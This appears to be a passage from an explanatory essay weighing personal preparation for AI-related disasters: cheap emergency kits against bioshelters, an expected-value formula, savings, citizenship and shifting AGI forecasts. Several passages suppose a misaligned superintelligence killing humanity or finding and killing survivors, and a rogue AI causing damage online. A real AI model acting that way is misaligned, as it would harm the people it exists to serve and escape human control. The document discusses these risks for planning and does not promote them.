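Someone can accept Coxon's warning and still see no reason to buy a shelter. On forums about AI risk, the usual reply to a would-be prepper is that advanced AI will either leave nearly everyone alive, in which case few people need a shelter, or kill everyone, including people in shelters. One participant argued that this holds even for a nuclear war started by a misaligned AI, because the AI would still exist afterwards and would probably kill the survivors.

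Another participant doubted that an AI would be so thorough, because even a superintelligence would need time, data and experiments to develop a weapon that reached every person on Earth. It might instead choose an easier plan that killed most people, and ignore a few survivors who lived without electricity on land with nothing worth mining. If so, a hut in a remote forest would be safer than a well-equipped bunker. But an AI that had already won would have plenty of time to find and kill the survivors later, so they might gain only a few years.

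The either-or argument is fairly convincing for a superintelligent AI trying to get rid of people, but much weaker for disasters that people cause with AI tools. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus doesn't need AGI, and most viruses would leave some survivors. Someone certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone can still expect a smaller disaster first.

### Disasters that some people survive

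Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, accepts that even the most luxurious bunker would not help if AI killed everyone, and that there is little point in preparing for continuity, in which life goes on much as before. Preparation can matter for the survivable catastrophes between these extremes, which Norman calls the "messy middle". These could include a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, a cyberattack on infrastructure, a rogue AI that does great damage online before people contain it, riots over the pace of change, and wars connected with AI.

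Norman favours preparations that are cheap and useful in many situations, so that nobody has to guess which disaster will come:

- A reusable respirator with P100 filters, for about £20 to £40. The owner should buy spare filters and practise getting a tight seal, which is easier without a beard.
- Better account security, including a password manager, two-factor authentication, updates and backups. Families should also agree to confirm any urgent request for money through another channel, because AI makes it easier to impersonate a relative.
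- Enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks without normal services. People with space and money might store enough for a month or two, though Norman is less sure the extra is worthwhile.

The respirator provides some of a bioshelter's protection for about a thousandth of the price of Fønix's model. Its filters catch fine particles about as well as a HEPA filter, so its main weakness is the seal against the face. US workplace rules rate a half-mask like this as cutting exposure only tenfold, and the wearer has to take it off to eat. It is therefore better suited to short outings, such as a trip to the pharmacy, than to months of continuous protection.

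Norman would spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on all this, then go back to helping to prevent the disaster.

### What a kit and a shelter are worth

A simple formula shows why a bag of supplies is easier to justify than a shelter:

**net value = p × s × V − c**

Here *p* is the chance that a catastrophe in which the preparation is usable happens during the years it lasts. The preparation costs *c* and raises the owner's chance of surviving that catastrophe by *s*, and the owner values their own life at *V* dollars. The chance of extinction is not counted in *p*, because the preparation would not be usable in that case.

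For most people, $10 million is a reasonable *V*. US government agencies use similar figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and economists derive such figures from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The costs below are actual or expected prices, except the cost of the kit, which is a round number. The values of *p*, *s* and *V* are illustrative.

| Preparation | c | p | s | V | p × s × V | Break-even p |
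|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency kit | $500 | 2% | 5% | $10 million | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Home-built bioshelter | $10,000 | 1% | 30% | $10 million | $30,000 | 0.33% |
| Fønix bioshelter | $39,000 | 1% | 30% | $10 million | $30,000 | 1.3% |
| Missile-silo apartment for a billionaire | $3 million | 1% | 30% | $1 billion | $3 million | 1% |

The kit has a one in a thousand chance of saving its owner's life. That chance is worth $10,000, twenty times the kit's price. The kit's *p* is higher than the shelter's because food and a mask are useful in more kinds of disaster. Even if 2 percent is twenty times too high, the kit breaks even.

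At *p* = 1 percent, the Fønix shelter is worth $9,000 less than its price, and it breaks even at 1.3 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic precisely enough to distinguish those two figures, so the formula can't settle whether the shelter is a good buy. Sharing it with a partner would double its value, but buyers who already own a kit should count only what the shelter adds. If the kit provides five of the thirty percentage points, the break-even *p* rises to nearly 1.6 percent.

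The forecast for AI also changes *V*. A person who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone soon after the pandemic has fewer expected years to protect. Halving *V* raises the Fønix shelter's break-even point to 2.6 percent, while the kit is still worth ten times its price. Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, makes the opposite adjustment. If AGI leads to medicine that greatly extends healthy life, a person who dies in 2028 loses far more than today's life expectancy suggests. Levin mainly recommends here avoiding motorcycles, drunk driving and other ordinary dangers.

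A billionaire can rationally pay far more than someone else who thinks a catastrophe is equally likely. *V* measures how much money a person would give up to reduce a risk, not the moral worth of their life, and a billionaire hardly misses $3 million. At a *V* of $1 billion, the silo apartment breaks even at *p* = 1 percent. This is another reason not to treat a founder's retreat as a sign of inside knowledge. The 30 percent gain may be too high an estimate for a long stay, given Rushkoff's doubts about guards and spare parts.

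### The cost of time

For most buyers, *c* should include time as well as money. If someone who earns $150,000 a year spends a week on the kit, that time is worth about $3,000, so the kit's full cost is $3,500, and it is still easily worthwhile. Six months building a homestead would cost the same person $75,000 in time, before buying any land.

Preparation is harder to justify for people who work on preventing an AI disaster and care about everyone's survival. Suppose that a year of one researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average, so losing a week of work means saving 0.16 fewer lives. The kit saves 0.001 of a life on average, counting only its owner. By this measure, even Norman's week saves fewer lives than the research it might replace, though the one in a billion is only an assumption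 and some researchers may achieve nothing or do harm. In practice, a researcher can order a mask and some tinned food in an evening, when they probably wouldn't have been working.

### Preparing later

Another objection is that people can wait to prepare. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, a forum post, argues in favour of prepping. A critic replied that AGI would probably be either harmless or lethal regardless of what anyone had stored. If AGI instead brought down civilization slowly without killing everyone, the critic thought there would be "quite a lot of time to prepare". The critic saw no significant chance of a sudden collapse that people could survive with supplies bought now.

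This is a good argument against buying a farm today to prepare for mass unemployment that may build up over years, but a weak one against preparing for a pandemic or a cyberattack. In a pandemic, everyone wants a respirator in the same week, and someone who waits until a cyberattack to buy food may not be able to pay by card. The kit is also cheap enough that waiting saves almost nothing.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved to the countryside in 2020 before COVID-19 restrictions began. He says in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) that he had a much more pleasant year than he would have had in London. His organization was slower, and he thinks its pandemic advice would have been more useful a week earlier. The podcast's host also learned of the virus early but felt unable to act on what he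 knew. An early warning is therefore useful only to people who have decided in advance what they would do with it.

The critic said another way to delay was to invest in AI companies now and buy supplies with the profits when trouble approached. The critic refused to do this because it would speed up the technology and raise the risk for everyone else. One person's shares in a huge company make very little difference to its funding, but the objection is stronger for a small company that needs the money.

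### Preparing as a signal

The post the critic was answering argues that becoming a prepper would be an "honest signal" of concern about AGI, since it takes money and effort. Its author warns people that a misaligned AGI could well cause a catastrophe in the next two decades or so, but finds that they don't take this seriously, often because the author lives as if nothing were going to happen. The supplies might also be useful, since the author thinks war, unrest and broken supply chains are more likely than an AI that tries to kill everyone.

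The author concedes that worries about AGI might lose credibility because people associate preppers with conspiracy theories. A cellar full of food is also a sensible response to many dangers, so neighbours have no particular reason to connect it with AI. It is an odd way to warn them about extinction, since stored food can't prevent it. Henry's donations and Coxon's resignation are clearer signals because each was a substantial sacrifice that makes little sense unless the person believed AI was dangerous.

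Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, rejects the idea behind this argument that people who fear AI should prove it by making drastic changes to their lives. He thinks it is fair to check the behaviour of someone who says the world will definitely end soon, but that much of normal life still makes sense for someone who thinks it might end and doesn't know when. He says that satisfying people who ask why you haven't burned your bridges is a "really bad reason" to burn them.

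### Spending or saving

A similar either-or argument applies to pensions and holidays, which involve far more money than a respirator. Levin, who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at more than 50 percent, tells readers to "take the Italy trip" because if AGI goes well, they will be so much richer in 2040 that their savings will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. Levin concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050, but advises against living on credit cards. Bricken's decision to stop saving for retirement follows the same logic.

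Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, starts from a similar premise but does nearly the opposite. He expects that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years, and that very capable AI would probably turn out either very good or very bad. He thinks his own choices would make little difference in either case and matter most if AI has a more modest effect, perhaps no more transformative than the internet's. He therefore saves for retirement and raises his children much as he would have anyway.

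Levin is right that a possible AI upheaval makes retirement savings less likely to be useful, while a trip taken this year is enjoyable in every scenario. But a mistake hurts most in Kaufman's scenario, because a fifth holiday in a year adds much less to someone's happiness than an empty pension takes away at 75. A worried person should therefore save somewhat less than usual, but not stop saving.

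How much less to save depends on whether money will still be useful after AGI. One forum writer suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before retirement, then saving that percentage of the normal amount, so someone who put the chance at 30 percent would save 30 percent as much. Todd told the Future of Life Institute that under formal models, the best change is far smaller, perhaps spending 1 or 2 percent more than usual. He also thinks that savings could grow a hundredfold in an AI investment boom and pay for things that nobody can buy now, such as extra years of healthy life.

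In a comment to Levin, Eli argued similarly that if $1,000 invested today became $1 million by 2040, it would be strange to spend it on a holiday. Levin replied that most people have no investment with an expected return like that, once they allow for catastrophe and for governments that redistribute wealth. A future in which small shareholders keep a large share of the world's resources would also require a delicate balance of power that permanently excluded billions of people but stopped the richest owners from taking everything from the small shareholders too. Levin then narrowed the claim to young people saving for a retirement they imagine will resemble life in 2026, and Eli agreed.

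The risk of unemployment is a better reason to save than the hope of getting rich. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance that this will happen to wages within 20 years. The figure is a researcher's guess, but a much smaller chance would still justify having some savings. Levin doubts that most people have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, but supports having an emergency fund.

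*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expresses a worry about society, according to a note added to it, though it sounds like an argument for buying shares. If factories and data centres no longer need workers, governments and companies have less reason to care what happens to people. A few thousand dollars in an index fund would offer little protection against that.

### Citizenship and location

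*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) recommends citizenship in a country likely to control AGI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally. If AI companies earn most of the world's income, the governments that can tax them will have the most to share, and they will probably share it with their own citizens first. However, nobody knows whether those governments will choose to share it at all. Emigration also takes years and can separate people from their families, so it is mainly worth considering for those who already wanted to move or can claim a second passport cheaply.

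Todd also recommends savings, a safe place outside the cities and a supportive community. The safe place is somewhat like a billionaire's retreat, but it could be a spare room at a relative's house in the country. He favours steps that would be useful even if AGI came late.

### Plans that depend on a date

Forecasts of AGI can change faster than people can change their lives. In December 2024 the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's median date for AGI was the end of 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. By February 2026 he had moved the median to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less in 2025 than he had predicted. In November 2026, mainly because of a METR report on research at Anthropic, he moved it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

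Jurkovic was right to revise his forecasts in response to evidence, and his first may yet prove correct. But the revisions would have hurt anyone who relied entirely on a single forecast. Someone who quit work in December 2024 with three years of savings would have learned fourteen months later that the money might run out two years early. Someone who treated the February forecast of almost four more years as certain would have learned in November that there might be little more than one year left.

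Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has also revised his forecast. He kept 2027 as his median for years and moved it to 2028 in February 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A year before that change, he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years.

Todd, who takes short timelines seriously, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that most people shouldn't act as if it were "three years or nothing". He described one scenario with AGI around 2028 to 2030, a slower one in which AI systems begin to automate AI research in the early 2030s, and one in which progress stalls for perhaps several decades. He was talking about careers, but households also need a budget that works in all three scenarios.

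Mowshowitz's financial advice is cautious for the same reason. He tells worried readers to keep building up assets and to avoid large debts other than a mortgage, because they would still have to repay a loan due in 2033 if the world hasn't ended. Americans can usually withdraw money from a retirement account early by paying a 10 percent penalty plus tax, so saving limits their options less than it seems to. Jurkovic argues that people in AI safety should also avoid debt because it could disqualify them from holding a security clearance if governments take control of the research.

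A wrong date could do the most harm when people rely on it to decide when to have children. Levin advises against rushing into parenthood, because fertility medicine in the 2030s should make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as it is for women in their thirties now. Norman disagrees with this more than with anything else on Levin's list, and Mowshowitz tells people to have children even if they think the world may end. Levin's advice might spare some people a hasty marriage, but a woman of 37 who waits for the new medicine and finds at 47 that it is still ten years away may have lost her chance to have a child.
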